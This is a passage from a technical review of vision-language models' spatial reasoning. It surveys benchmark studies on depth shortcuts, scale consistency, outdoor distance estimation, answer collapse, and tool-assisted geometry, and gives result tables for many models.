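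Min and colleagues could not get raw scores from the proprietary models, so they measured the accuracy of the models' yes-or-no answers instead. By default, GPT-5.2 got 67.3% right on consistent items and 55.2% on counter-examples. With reasoning on, it got 98.0% and 92.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on counter-examples (93.3%) than on consistent items (90.5%). These accuracies are not comparable with the probability scores in the table, because a model can usually be right without being confident. For example, after extra training on 2 million samples, NVILA-Lite-2B had a probability score of 0.812, but 97.7% of its answers were correct.

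### More training data

Spatial training should reduce reliance on the rule, but it could reinforce the rule if most of the training pictures are ordinary photographs. Min and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a mixture of five spatial datasets, at four sizes. The table gives the gap between consistent items and counter-examples, in percentage points for EmbSpatial-Bench and on a 0-to-1 scale for SpatialTunnel.

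| Model and test | No extra training | 80,000 samples | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B, EmbSpatial-Bench | 28.6 | 31.1 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 25.8 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, EmbSpatial-Bench | 21.9 | 42.2 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, EmbSpatial-Bench | 22.1 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| Molmo-7B, SpatialTunnel | 0.078 | 0.021 | 0.184 | 0.198 | 0.073 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, SpatialTunnel | 0.033 | 0.124 | 0.267 | 0.157 | 0.127 |
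| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SpatialTunnel | 0.416 | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.202 | 0.295 |

For Molmo and NVILA, the accuracy gap between consistent items and counter-examples on photographs widened and then narrowed. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it kept widening as the number of samples increased beyond the smallest amount. With 2 million samples, the model's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9% on consistent items and fell from 32.6% to 24.0% on counter-examples. Its overall EmbSpatial-Bench score, which also covers the picture-plane relations, rose from 62.3% to 65.7%, so the drop on counter-examples can't be seen from that score alone.

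The gap can also narrow because a model gets worse on consistent items. On CV-Bench, training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 800,000 samples shrank its gap from 20.1 points to 2.7, but its accuracy on consistent items dropped from 75.5% to 61.2%. In the tunnel, all its retrained versions scored about 0.5 overall, so they had learned nothing usable about depth there.

RoboRefer and Qwen3-VL-235B, which had much more training, had small gaps in the tunnel and on CV-Bench. On EmbSpatial-Bench, however, RoboRefer lost 27.3 points on counter-examples, more than the 21.9 lost by the model it was built on. RoboRefer's training also differed in kind as well as amount, since it learned partly from depth images.

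### Directions in the hidden states

Min and colleagues also looked for the confusion in the models' hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for one word or image patch at one of its layers. The researchers asked a question such as "Is the cup above or below the kettle?", asked it again with the two objects swapped, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, at a layer partway through the model. Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes most of what the two questions share, including the picture and the object names, and leaves a difference vector that reflects the reversal of the relation.

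They repeated this over many pictures for left and right, above and below, and far and close, and computed two measures. Coherence is the average cosine similarity between the difference vectors for one axis, after reversing the sign of those from the opposite relation. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. High coherence means the model represents "farther" as nearly the same shift in every picture.

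The entanglement index compares the average vectors for the vertical and depth relations:

¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

If the cosine similarity is 0.4 between "above" and "far" and between "below" and "close", and −0.4 between "above" and "close" and between "below" and "far", the index is 0.4. An index of zero would mean that height and distance have no consistent connection.

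| Model | Left–right coherence | Above–below coherence | Far–close coherence | Entanglement | EmbSpatial-Bench counter-examples correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.075 | 0.279 | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.367 | 0.293 | 0.043 | 0.457 | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2 million samples | 0.485 | 0.586 | 0.052 | 0.472 | 24.0% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.323 | 0.289 | 0.052 | 0.539 | 27.1% |
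| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million samples | 0.241 | 0.553 | 0.104 | 0.550 | 41.1% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.649 | 0.830 | 0.182 | 0.362 | 59.7% |

Distance is the least coherent axis in every model, and above–below and far–close always overlap in the direction expected from perspective. Distance coherence predicts accuracy on counter-examples better than the entanglement index does. Coherence measured on rendered tunnel scenes also predicted accuracy on photographs, with correlations of 0.759 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.804 for CV-Bench. A low entanglement index on its own is less informative, since Molmo-7B has the lowest value in the table and still got barely a third of the counter-examples right.

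Most of the models in these correlations are versions of the same three models, so there are fewer independent cases than data points. The researchers chose the layer separately for each family, but the ranking of models barely changed when they picked other plausible layers at random.

A pattern in a model's hidden states may not affect its answers. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to read "above" or "below" from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it was right 94% of the time. But the model answered these questions about equally well with the photograph (58.5%) and with a grey rectangle (59.6%). It tended to answer "above", and the classifier had learned to detect that tendency. The tunnel scores are therefore firmer evidence of the shortcut than the entanglement index.

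### Tests on other models

Zou and Marttinen (October 2026) reported the same effect in eleven VLMs from five families in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*. They rendered pairs of objects in a room and varied depth, apparent size and vertical position independently. When the nearer object was also larger and lower in the picture, Qwen3-VL-8B got 94.4% right. When the nearer object was higher and the two looked equally large, it got 42.8%. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 7.4%, so it almost always judged the lower object to be nearer. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to reason without relying on the cues lowered its accuracy to 36.0%.

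The same test on indoor photographs with sensor-measured depth produced a smaller drop, from 89.2% to 75.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Objects can hang in mid-air in the rendered rooms but rarely do in photographs, so the results on photographs are a better guide to everyday errors.

The model's hidden states contained the correct order even when its answer was wrong. A classifier trained on the hidden states of the two objects identified the nearer one in 99.0% of the rendered conflicts. When Zou and Marttinen strengthened that signal inside Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. The method is not a general fix, because it lowered the model's CV-Bench score from 95.7% to 93.5%.

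The newest models still show the effect on photographs, though it lowers their overall scores only slightly. Dan tested three of them at a low reasoning setting on CV-Bench's 600 depth questions, 88 of which contradict the rule that the lower box is nearer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98.2% overall, Gemini 3.6 Flash 95.7% and GPT-5.5 95.0%. On the 88 contrary questions, they scored about 90%, 77% and 80%, which is 10, 22 and 18 points lower than on the rest. These questions make up 15% of the total but account for 60 to 82% of each model's mistakes.

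Dan also rendered objects on pedestals so that the higher one was sometimes nearer. On the 16 questions where it was, the three models answered 16, 15 and 16 correctly. Models can apparently discount an object's height when the image clearly shows what it stands on, and Dan suggests that the mistakes on photographs come from scenes where the support is hard to see. Sixteen questions are too few to rule out a moderate failure rate. In *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry*, a 2026 study, GPT-5.5 had to pick the nearer of two points. It was right 86.9% of the time when the higher point was farther and 69.0% when the higher point was nearer.

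Weaker models may not use the cue at all. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, generated pictures that each contain only one or two depth cues. Twelve mostly older VLMs scored between 47% and 56% on a two-way choice, no better than guessing. They scored highest, by a small margin, when the cues included height or relative size. These results fit those of the untrained NVILA-Lite-2B, which had a small gap in the tunnel and answered almost at random.

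### Reasonable use and overuse

Objects higher in the picture are usually farther away, so a model that can't judge depth clearly from the image should use this rule, just as it should use the typical height of a kettle. But models may rely on the rule more than its accuracy justifies.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B relies on height in the picture to judge distance. The model's vision encoder cuts the picture into patches and attaches a code to each patch for its row and column. The researchers reversed the row codes, so that the top patches carried the codes of the bottom ones, without changing any pixels. This changed 43.9% of the model's answers on one half of CV-Bench's depth questions, while reversing the column codes changed 19.7%. Reversing the row codes changed 51.0% of the answers that had followed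 the height rule, which treats the higher object as farther away, and 17.2% of those that had gone against it. Scrambling the row codes at random had a similar but weaker effect, so the result shows only that the model needs intact row codes to use the rule. The pattern did not appear on EmbSpatial-Bench.

On CV-Bench, the same model's answers agreed with the rule on 84.9% of the questions, and the rule was right on the same percentage. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model uses the cue without overusing it.

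A large accuracy gap between the two groups is compatible with that conclusion. Suppose 85 of 100 questions are consistent with the rule and 15 are counter-examples, and a model makes five mistakes in each group. It agrees with the rule on 80 + 5 = 85 questions, as often as the rule is right, but its accuracy is 94% on the consistent questions and 67% on the counter-examples. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-235B made 7 mistakes on consistent questions and 6 on counter-examples in CV-Bench, so it agreed with the rule on 362 of 428 questions, while the rule was right on 363.

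Using height as a substitute for distance is defensible only where the rule is usually right. In the tunnel it is right about half the time, and the ceiling and walls make that visible, so Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 0.360 on counter-examples is a fault. LLaVA-OneVision's 7.4% in the rendered rooms is also a fault if the floor and walls there gave it enough evidence to judge depth.

### Apparent size and closeness in the picture

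Apparent size can also stand in for depth, since nearer objects tend to look larger, but it is a weaker cue than height. In the indoor photographs of Zou and Marttinen, the lower object was nearer in 76.3% of the pairs that clearly differed in height, while the larger-looking object was nearer in only 58.1% of the pairs that clearly differed in size. Conflicts between height and distance hurt eight of their eleven models more than conflicts between size and distance did.

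Min and colleagues made a version of the tunnel in which the farther object grows as the nearer one shrinks. The 2 million extra training samples raised Molmo-7B's average score in this version from 0.589 to 0.801, but the difference between its scores at the easiest and the most misleading sizes also grew, from 0.057 to 0.246. NVILA-Lite-2B changed in the same way. Dan found no reliable gap linked to box size for the frontier models on CV-Bench.

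A model can also mistake closeness in the picture for closeness in the room, and this error matters more for measurement. Suppose a cup is 2 m from the camera, with a refrigerator 3 m behind it and a chair 1 m to its side. In the picture, the refrigerator may touch the cup while the chair is 500 pixels away, even though the chair is nearer to the cup in the room.

In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to a third, choosing the one nearer in the picture is right 80.2% of the time. The frontier models that Dan tested scored 19 to 48 points lower on the 119 questions where this rule fails than on those where it works. GPT-5.5 had the largest drop and got only about half of the 119 right, although it scored 90.3% overall. Its answers also tracked closeness in the picture more tightly than the correct answers did, which is evidence that it overuses the rule. *Disentangling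 3D Modeling from Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar split for Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 98.96% on questions where the rule works and 52.94% where it fails. The rule would score only 34.30% on the corresponding questions in 3DSRBench, so a model that relies on it would look competent on CV-Bench and fail 3DSRBench.

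## Whether estimates change when the scene or the viewpoint changes

A tester can check whether a model measures distance by changing either a real length or only the camera's position, then comparing the model's answers. If someone moves the refrigerator away from the cup, the estimated distance between them should increase. If only the camera moves, the estimate should stay the same, even though both objects occupy different pixels. The table gives hypothetical answers from three kinds of model, each shown three views of two arrangements.

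| Model | Refrigerator 3 m from the cup | Refrigerator 5 m from the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Measures, with some error | 2.9, 3.3, 3.1 | 4.7, 5.2, 4.8 |
| Repeats a favourite number | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Treats distance in the picture as distance in the room | 1.5, 3.0, 4.0 | 2.5, 5.0, 6.5 |

The model that repeats the same number is the most consistent across views, and it is also the most accurate in the first arrangement. Its fault becomes visible only when the refrigerator moves. Consistency across views can therefore rule out the third model, but it can't distinguish a model that measures from one that repeats a number.

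### Rooms with the wrong proportions

*From Indoor to Open World* tests whether estimates change with the scene, using two versions of 20 rendered rooms, such as bathrooms and bedrooms. In one version, the objects are of ordinary size. The other has the same layout and camera positions but implausible sizes, such as a tiny bathtub or an oversized plant. Models and people watched a video in which the camera stands in the middle of the room and turns through two full circles, one tilted down and one tilted up. Each version has 120 questions about sizes and distances, scored by mean relative accuracy (MRA).

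| | Size, normal rooms | Size, altered rooms | Distance, normal rooms | Distance, altered rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7 | 29.7 | 37.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.5 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 33.0 |
| People | 62.5 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 51.4 |

When sizes were altered, Gemini's size score fell by 25 points and people's fell by 2. The main text gives Gemini's lower score as 28.3, but the detailed results in the supplement list that score as Qwen's. The human scores show that the videos contained enough evidence to judge the altered sizes, so scale ambiguity does not explain the models' lower scores.

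The models could have earned their remaining 28 to 30 points without measuring anything, by recalling typical sizes, which would still score on the objects that had changed least. If an object is 1.5 times its usual size, answering with the usual size is 33% too low but still scores 0.4. The same answer scores 0 once the object is twice or half its usual size.

Distance scores fell less. The researchers suggest that the models judge distances from the sizes of familiar objects, so an error in the bathtub's length also causes an error in its estimated distance from the door. Qwen's 10-point drop fits this explanation. Gemini's 4-point drop is too small to support much of a conclusion with so few questions.

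The researchers also showed Gemini a bed built at one third of normal size, 0.75 m long. It answered 1.9 m because the object was a double bed. That answer is reasonable when nothing else is in the picture, because an accurate miniature can look like the full-size object. Gemini still answered 1.9 m after they added a real cat to the scene, although a bed that long would make the cat about two and a half times its actual size. This is a single example, but it shows the kind of failure that the altered rooms measure.

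### Changing the stated scale

A test can also keep the images fixed and change the scale given in the question. Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, extended QuantiPhy's test of this kind, using 159 of its video questions. They multiplied every real-world quantity in the prompt, such as a ball's diameter, by the same factor α, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. The video is equally consistent with the new numbers, so the correct answer is exactly α times the original.

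They summarize a model's response by its slope, where ŷ is the answer:

s = d log ŷ / d log α

A slope of 1 means the answer fully follows the stated scale, and a slope of 0 means it does not depend on it. The slope corresponds to the weight w in the earlier formula for combining a measurement with a usual size. Because the prompt states the scale as a fact, its weight should be 1.

| Model | MRA, α = 0.01 | MRA, α = 1 | MRA, α = 100 | Median slope |
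|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 52.6 | 29.8 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.5 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 0.86 |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.7 | 45.4 | 17.8 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5 | 43.5 | 22.1 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.8 | 42.0 | 22.8 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.1 | 40.1 | 18.4 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.0 | 29.5 | 26.2 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.6 | 27.3 | 24.7 | 0.71 |

With a slope of 0.7, a tenfold increase in the stated scale raises the answer only about fivefold. Every model was most accurate when the objects had their real sizes.

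Reliance on the usual sizes of objects explains part of the shortfall. The median slope was 0.42 on internet footage, where objects are easy to recognise, and 0.93 on clips with the background removed. Tan and colleagues also rewrote the reference in millimetres or kilometres, which leaves the scene unchanged, and compared two models' answers with the originals. Only 13% to 30% of the answers stayed the same, and 40% to 58% changed by more than a factor of two. Some of the lost accuracy at extreme scales may therefore come from mishandling units and unusual numbers.

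The test is also easy to set up unfairly, because some questions give both the camera's distance and an object's size, and scaling only the size makes the prompt inconsistent. On such questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had a slope of 0.14 when only the stated size changed and 0.76 when all the stated measurements changed together.

### OpenBench and the world outside the room

OpenBench, the main benchmark in *From Indoor to Open World*, tests whether spatial skill carries over from furnished rooms to larger spaces, where typical distances are harder to guess. It first appeared in December 2025, and the version published in June 2026 uses the name OSI-Bench.

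The researchers pushed a cart at walking pace through more than 200 places, including campuses, parks, plazas and large shopping malls. The cart carried a pair of synchronized cameras about 1.4 m above the ground, a laser scanner (LiDAR) to measure distance, and motion and GPS sensors. They kept about 20 hours of video and used about 6 for the benchmark, in clips of 15 to 30 seconds.

The stereo cameras and motion sensor give the camera's path in metres, and the LiDAR gives the distance to points on each object. Vision models detect and track the objects, which are numbered on the video because a street can have many identical lamps. A program writes the questions from templates, a VLM screens them, and people review the doubtful ones. The final set has 8,736 questions in nine tasks.

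Compared with hand measurements, the object positions were off by an average of 0.68 m in a mall and 0.79 m on a campus. Errors of this size matter little for objects 38 m apart, but if the stored distance is 4 m and the true distance is 4.8 m, an answer of 4.8 m scores only 0.6.

The tasks fall into three tiers, which are relational, static metric (fixed lengths) and kinematic (motion). Relational questions have four options, while the other two tiers require a number and are scored with MRA. The table gives scores on a subset of 270 questions, 30 per task, that five people also answered.

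| Tier | Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Which object is closest to another | 85.7 | 53.1 | 37.5 | 56.3 |
| Relational | Direction from a given standpoint | 83.3 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 23.1 |
| Relational | Shape of the camera's route | 73.7 | 46.7 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| Static metric | Distance from the camera | 43.9 | 39.7 | 35.3 | 26.2 |
| Static metric | Distance between two objects | 39.2 | 33.8 | 25.3 | 10.9 |
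| Static metric | Objects within a given distance | 67.5 | 40.3 | 12.8 | 32.8 |
| Kinematic | How far something moved | 42.9 | 22.2 | 9.2 | 14.4 |
| Kinematic | Speed | 65.8 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 37.2 |
| Kinematic | How far the camera travelled | 66.8 | 40.0 | 33.0 | 52.3 |

The scores from the altered rooms only partly support the conclusion that people can measure and models can't. People were much better than Gemini at relations and motion, but only slightly better at estimating fixed distances. They scored only 39.2 on the distance between two objects, even after seeing 20 worked answers to get used to the scale. Gemini scored 33.8, and 30 questions are too few to establish a gap that small. People's largest lead, 60 points, was on direction, where Gemini scored about as well as someone guessing. They also led by 33 points on which object is closest to another, and by 21 to 38 points on the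 three kinematic tasks, whose answers are in metres or metres per second.

The conditions did not favour every model equally. Gemini received the full video, while the GPT models received 32 frames at low resolution.

#### Gains on VSI-Bench that did not carry over

The researchers compared older and newer versions of two families of open-weight models:

| Model | VSI-Bench, overall | OpenBench, overall | OpenBench, distance between objects |
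|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-40B | 37.3 | 22.9 | 19.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.4 | 26.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.7 | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.5 | 32.2 | 11.5 |

InternVL gained 24.1 points on the indoor VSI-Bench but only 4 on OpenBench, and its score on the distance between objects fell by more than half. Qwen showed the same pattern. The distance questions use the same template in both benchmarks, so the wording does not explain the drop. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 26.1 on the outdoor distance questions, more than twice the score of the much larger and newer Qwen3-VL-32B.

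The researchers think the newer models learned regularities in the indoor questions, and note that InternVL3.5's developers had added training data that resembles the benchmarks. A model trained on room-sized distances could well guess a few metres for objects 20 m apart, though the scores alone do not show that this happened. The newer InternVL model improved on other outdoor tasks. Its score for how far something moved rose from 10.0 to 20.3, and its speed score rose from 22.0 to 31.4. The training seems to have helped with some skills but worsened outdoor distance estimates.

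#### The same questions without the video

Across OpenBench, seeing the video raised six models' average scores by 2.2 to 12.4 points and people's by 22.6 points. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models answer largely from prior knowledge. On questions about the distance between two objects, however, the video added 16.2 points for Gemini, 7.7 to 12.5 for the other models and 13.5 for people. People's larger average gain came mostly from other tasks, above all judging which object is closest, where the video added 60.7 points to their score.

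The human blind score on direction also looks doubtful. The video added 23.3 points, so if people's score with it was the 83.3 in the table above, they got 60% right without it, although guessing among four options gives 25%.

On questions about how far something moved, OpenAI's model scored 13.6 points lower with the video than without it. Each question gives the start and end times, so a model without the video can estimate the distance by multiplying an ordinary walking speed by the seconds between them.

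#### Handing over the true positions

The researchers also gave two models the geometry in the prompt. They used pairs of objects that never appear in the same frame, so the distance depends on how the camera moved between one sighting and the other:

d = ‖(R·p₂ + T) − p₁‖

Here p₁ and p₂ are the objects' positions relative to the camera at the two moments, R is the camera's rotation between them and T is its movement. Suppose a lamp is 1 m to the right and 5 m ahead at the first moment. The camera then moves 4 m forward without turning, and a bench is now 1 m to the left and 3 m ahead. In the first camera's coordinates the bench is 7 m ahead, so it is 2 m to the left of the lamp and 2 m beyond it, and the two are about 2.8 m apart.

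| What the prompt gives | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The formula only | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| The formula and one object's position | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| The formula and both positions | 33.8 | 40.0 |
| The formula and the camera's movement | 32.5 | 22.9 |
| The formula, both positions and the movement | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Both positions and the movement, no formula | 59.2 | 85.4 |

Both models scored 98.8 when given every quantity, so arithmetic did not limit their scores. That result does not measure their use of the video, because the answer can be computed from the text alone. The scores also stayed at or below 40 when the models had both positions and needed only the camera's movement. A single photograph avoids that difficulty because both objects are in the same frame, so the calculation needs only their two positions.

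### The same distance from several viewpoints

*Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) tests the other case, in which the camera moves and the scene stays the same. Its evaluation, ViewDiag, uses single images instead of video. For each question, the model is given an image with two marked regions and has to estimate the distance between them in metres. Each pair of regions appears in 2 to 10 images taken from different positions. Of the 1,308 questions, which cover 176 pairs, 941 use rendered rooms from Hypersim, 72 use scanned rooms from ScanNet, and 295 use KITTI360 street scenes recorded from a car. The reference answers come from the depth and camera data in those collections.

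The models are small open-weight VLMs, including SpatialRGPT and DepthLM, a VLM trained to predict depth in metres. A geometry-only baseline with no language model estimates depth using ZoeDepth, the depth model from the SpatialVLM pipeline. It takes the median depth for each region, places the two region centres in space and calculates the distance between them. It also needs the camera's focal length, which the VLMs' prompts did not include.

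#### Measuring collapse onto a few values

A model that answers "2 metres" to most questions will look stable from any viewpoint. Bhat and Yamasaki use two measures to detect this. Top-1 mass is the share of questions that receive the model's most common answer. Effective support estimates how many different answers the model really uses:

effective support = 1 / Σ p(y)²

where p(y) is the share of questions that receive the answer y. A model that answers 2 m half the time, and 1 m and 3 m a quarter of the time each, has a top-1 mass of 0.5 and an effective support of 1 / (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) ≈ 2.7.

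| Model | Average error | Top-1 mass | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth, geometry only | 4.59 m | 0.01 | 449.8 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 m | 0.04 | 147.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 0.19 | 12.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 m | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 0.40 | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 0.56 | 3.2 |

LLaVA gave the same number to more than half of the questions. Qwen2-VL-7B used the equivalent of about seven different answers for 176 pairs of regions whose distances range from under 2 m to more than 50 m. Such a model must repeat the same wrong distance for many pairs across views, and example sequences in the paper show VLMs doing so.

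A wider spread of estimates is not always better. The distance between two regions is the same in every view, so there are at most 176 different correct answers. ZoeDepth's effective support is 450, so its estimates for the same pair change from one image to the next. A narrow spread also doesn't always mean that a model is insensitive, because a model that measures well but rounds to whole metres will often repeat answers in a small room.

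#### Where the geometry baseline is ahead

The supplement to *Consistent Yet Wrong* gives the average error in metres for each collection:

| Model | Hypersim | ScanNet | KITTI360 | Top-1 mass on KITTI360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth, geometry only | 3.79 | 0.85 | 8.10 | 0.01 |
| DepthLM | 3.14 | 1.24 | 15.34 | 0.04 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.35 | 0.71 | 16.72 | 0.23 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 3.42 | 0.58 | 17.32 | 0.48 |
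| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.65 | 1.03 | 16.57 | 0.63 |
| SpatialRGPT | 3.60 | 0.74 | 21.78 | 0.64 |

ZoeDepth's lead comes entirely from the street scenes. It had the largest error of the six on Hypersim. On ScanNet, MiniCPM-V-4.5 had the smallest error even though it gave the same answer to 46% of the questions. Indoor distances are similar enough that repeating a few numbers can be as accurate as estimating depth explicitly.

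That strategy fails on the streets. SpatialRGPT gave the same answer to 64% of the questions there and was wrong by 22 m on average. For pairs between 50 and 100 m apart, the errors of four VLMs, including DepthLM, averaged 60 to 71 m. These errors are close to the full distances, so the models probably answered with a small fraction of the true distance. The baseline may do better outdoors partly because it has the focal length, but the size of the VLMs' errors fits the explanation suggested by OpenBench, that models apply indoor distances to outdoor scenes.

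#### What the hidden states add

Bhat and Yamasaki also compared the hidden states of three models, using 512 pairs of views for which a model gave the same answer to within 0.1 m. In Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM, the hidden states differed noticeably in every pair although the answers matched. They call this decision collapse and take it as a sign that the models discard visual evidence.

The evidence for that reading is weak, because a model that measured correctly would also produce different hidden states and the same distance for two views of one refrigerator. The result for SpatialRGPT is more informative, because its hidden states were nearly identical across views and so barely encoded the change of viewpoint.

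### Whether the answers follow the truth

A consistency test must be combined with a test of whether a model's answers rise and fall with the true values. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) uses correlation for the second test. Its images contain no objects with a usual size, only a set of blue points and a set of red points on a grid, with one set shifted, stretched or rotated relative to the other. The paper calls a model a "perceiver" on a numerical task if the model's answers correlate with the true values at 0.5 or higher and its most common answer covers less than half of the questions.

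When asked how far to rotate the points, GPT-4o answered 45 degrees 98% of the time. When asked how much the points were stretched on a polar grid, it used only three values, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, all outside the true range of 0.71 to 1.30. Its answers still correlated with the truth at 0.62 because it usually identified correctly whether the points had shrunk or grown, an ability that an error score would have missed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in 2026, reached correlations of about 0.8 on the same task, so some newer models can estimate magnitudes. None of the open-weight models was a perceiver on any numerical task. Rotation was harder, and only people passed the threshold, and on only one of the two grids.

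A lower average error can be misleading. After Gazak and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 rotation questions, its average error fell from 22.3 to 10.5 degrees. But 44% of its answers were now one of three values that happened to lie closer to the average rotation, and its accuracy on the direction of rotation was still 51%, no better than guessing. The images are not photographs and no answer is in metres, so the results don't measure how well a model estimates the scale of a real scene.

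Varied answers are no better evidence of perception than repeated ones. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, some models always answered "3" when asked, without an image, how many floors were visible. When these models reasoned first, their answers varied more, and their score fell by 11 points.

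## Whether the fault lies in perceiving scale or in reasoning about it

A model that gives the wrong distance from a cup to a refrigerator may have misjudged the scale of the room, or it may have judged the scale well but made a mistake in working out the answer. Researchers can separate these faults by giving the model a depth map, a known length or an exact calculator, one at a time, and seeing which scores rise.

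### Handing the geometry to tools

Grange and Glantz tried this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight VLM, on ReVSI-Bench, a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench with questions about videos of rooms. In this benchmark, the distance between two objects is the gap between their nearest surfaces, and an object's size is the length of its longest side. There are separate question sets for models that see 16, 32 or 64 frames or the whole video. Grange and Glantz used only the scenes from ARKitScenes, a collection that also records the camera's position and focal length for every frame.

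To find the distance from a television to a wall picture, the model first calls a detector, which fits a 3D box to the television in the frame that shows it best. A second tool uses the camera's recorded position to place that box in the room. The model repeats both steps for the picture, and a third tool calculates the distance:

d = max(0, ‖c₂ − c₁‖ − r₁ − r₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the centres of the boxes, and r₁ and r₂ are how far each box extends from its centre toward the other box. The model passes only object names between the tools, so it never handles coordinates or does arithmetic. In one example the centres were 3.34 m apart, the tool returned 3.05 m, and the reference answer was 3.20 m.

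The table gives mean relative accuracy (MRA) for distance and size, and the percentage of correct choices for the other two tasks. The detector is WildDet3D, the best of the three tested.

| Task | No frames | Frames only | Tools with a real detector | Tools with true boxes | True boxes, no VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between objects | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Object size | – | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
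| Which object is nearest or farthest | 30.2 | 39.1 | 67.4 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Direction from a standpoint | 28.3 | 25.9 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

In the last column, a script called the tools in the right order. Letting the VLM make those calls instead lowered the distance score by only 0.03, while replacing true boxes with detected ones lowered it by another 0.20. So with tools, most of the remaining error came from perception.

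This does not show why the model scored only 0.46 without tools, because the tools replaced both its perception and its arithmetic. Arithmetic is an unlikely cause, since two other models scored 98.8 in the outdoor video test described in the previous section when the prompt contained every position and the formula.

Tools with poor perception lowered the model's distance score, from 0.46 unaided to 0.26 and 0.32 with the other two detectors. A pipeline that combined 2D boxes with a depth map also scored below 0.46, and its worst single error was 10,187 m.

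Direction is the task where the VLM itself was clearly at fault. It scored 80%, although its boxes would have allowed 100%, because it called no tool on 23% of the questions and answered from the frames instead. How well it used the tools also depended on how the researchers worded the error messages. In a test on 80 questions, rewriting each message to name the missing step raised the distance score from 0.58 to 0.88.

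The test conditions favoured the tools. Grange and Glantz used the true boxes to pick the one or two frames that the tools received, whereas the unaided model had to search all 16. The tools also received the true camera positions, and the detectors had been trained on other scenes from the same collection. None of this help is available for an ordinary photograph, so the gain from the tools would probably be smaller there.

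### Why object size hardly moved

The size tool reads the longest side straight from the detected box, so any error in the box becomes an error in the answer. The longest side of WildDet3D's boxes was off by a median of 14.3%. An error of that size scores an MRA of 0.8, so half of the boxes scored at least 0.8. The overall score was 0.61, so the other half must have averaged about 0.4 or less.

Errors in the dimensions of the boxes affect distances less than sizes. Suppose two chairs have centres 3 m apart and each is 0.6 m deep, which leaves a gap of 2.4 m. If the detector makes both boxes 14% too large, the gap comes out at 2.32 m, an error of 3.5%, which earns full marks. The true camera positions probably help too. When two objects appear in different frames, part of the distance between them is the camera's movement, which the tools can calculate in metres from those positions. A size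 comes from a single frame, so camera movement doesn't help to measure it.

The unaided model also started from a higher score on size, probably because a model can estimate an object's size from what is typical for its kind. *ReVSI* repeated its size questions with the videos replaced by black frames. InternVL3.5-38B scored 70.2 out of 100 with the real frames and 48.6 with the black ones. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.6 to 0.3, but the prompt told the models to rely on visual evidence, so the low score suggests that the model did not guess, rather than that it had not learned typical sizes.

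Larger models show the same contrast between size and distance without tools. These are MRA scores out of 100 on ReVSI-Bench for models released in 2025:

| Model | Distance between objects | Object size |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent answer | 40.1 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7 | 79.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 70.4 |

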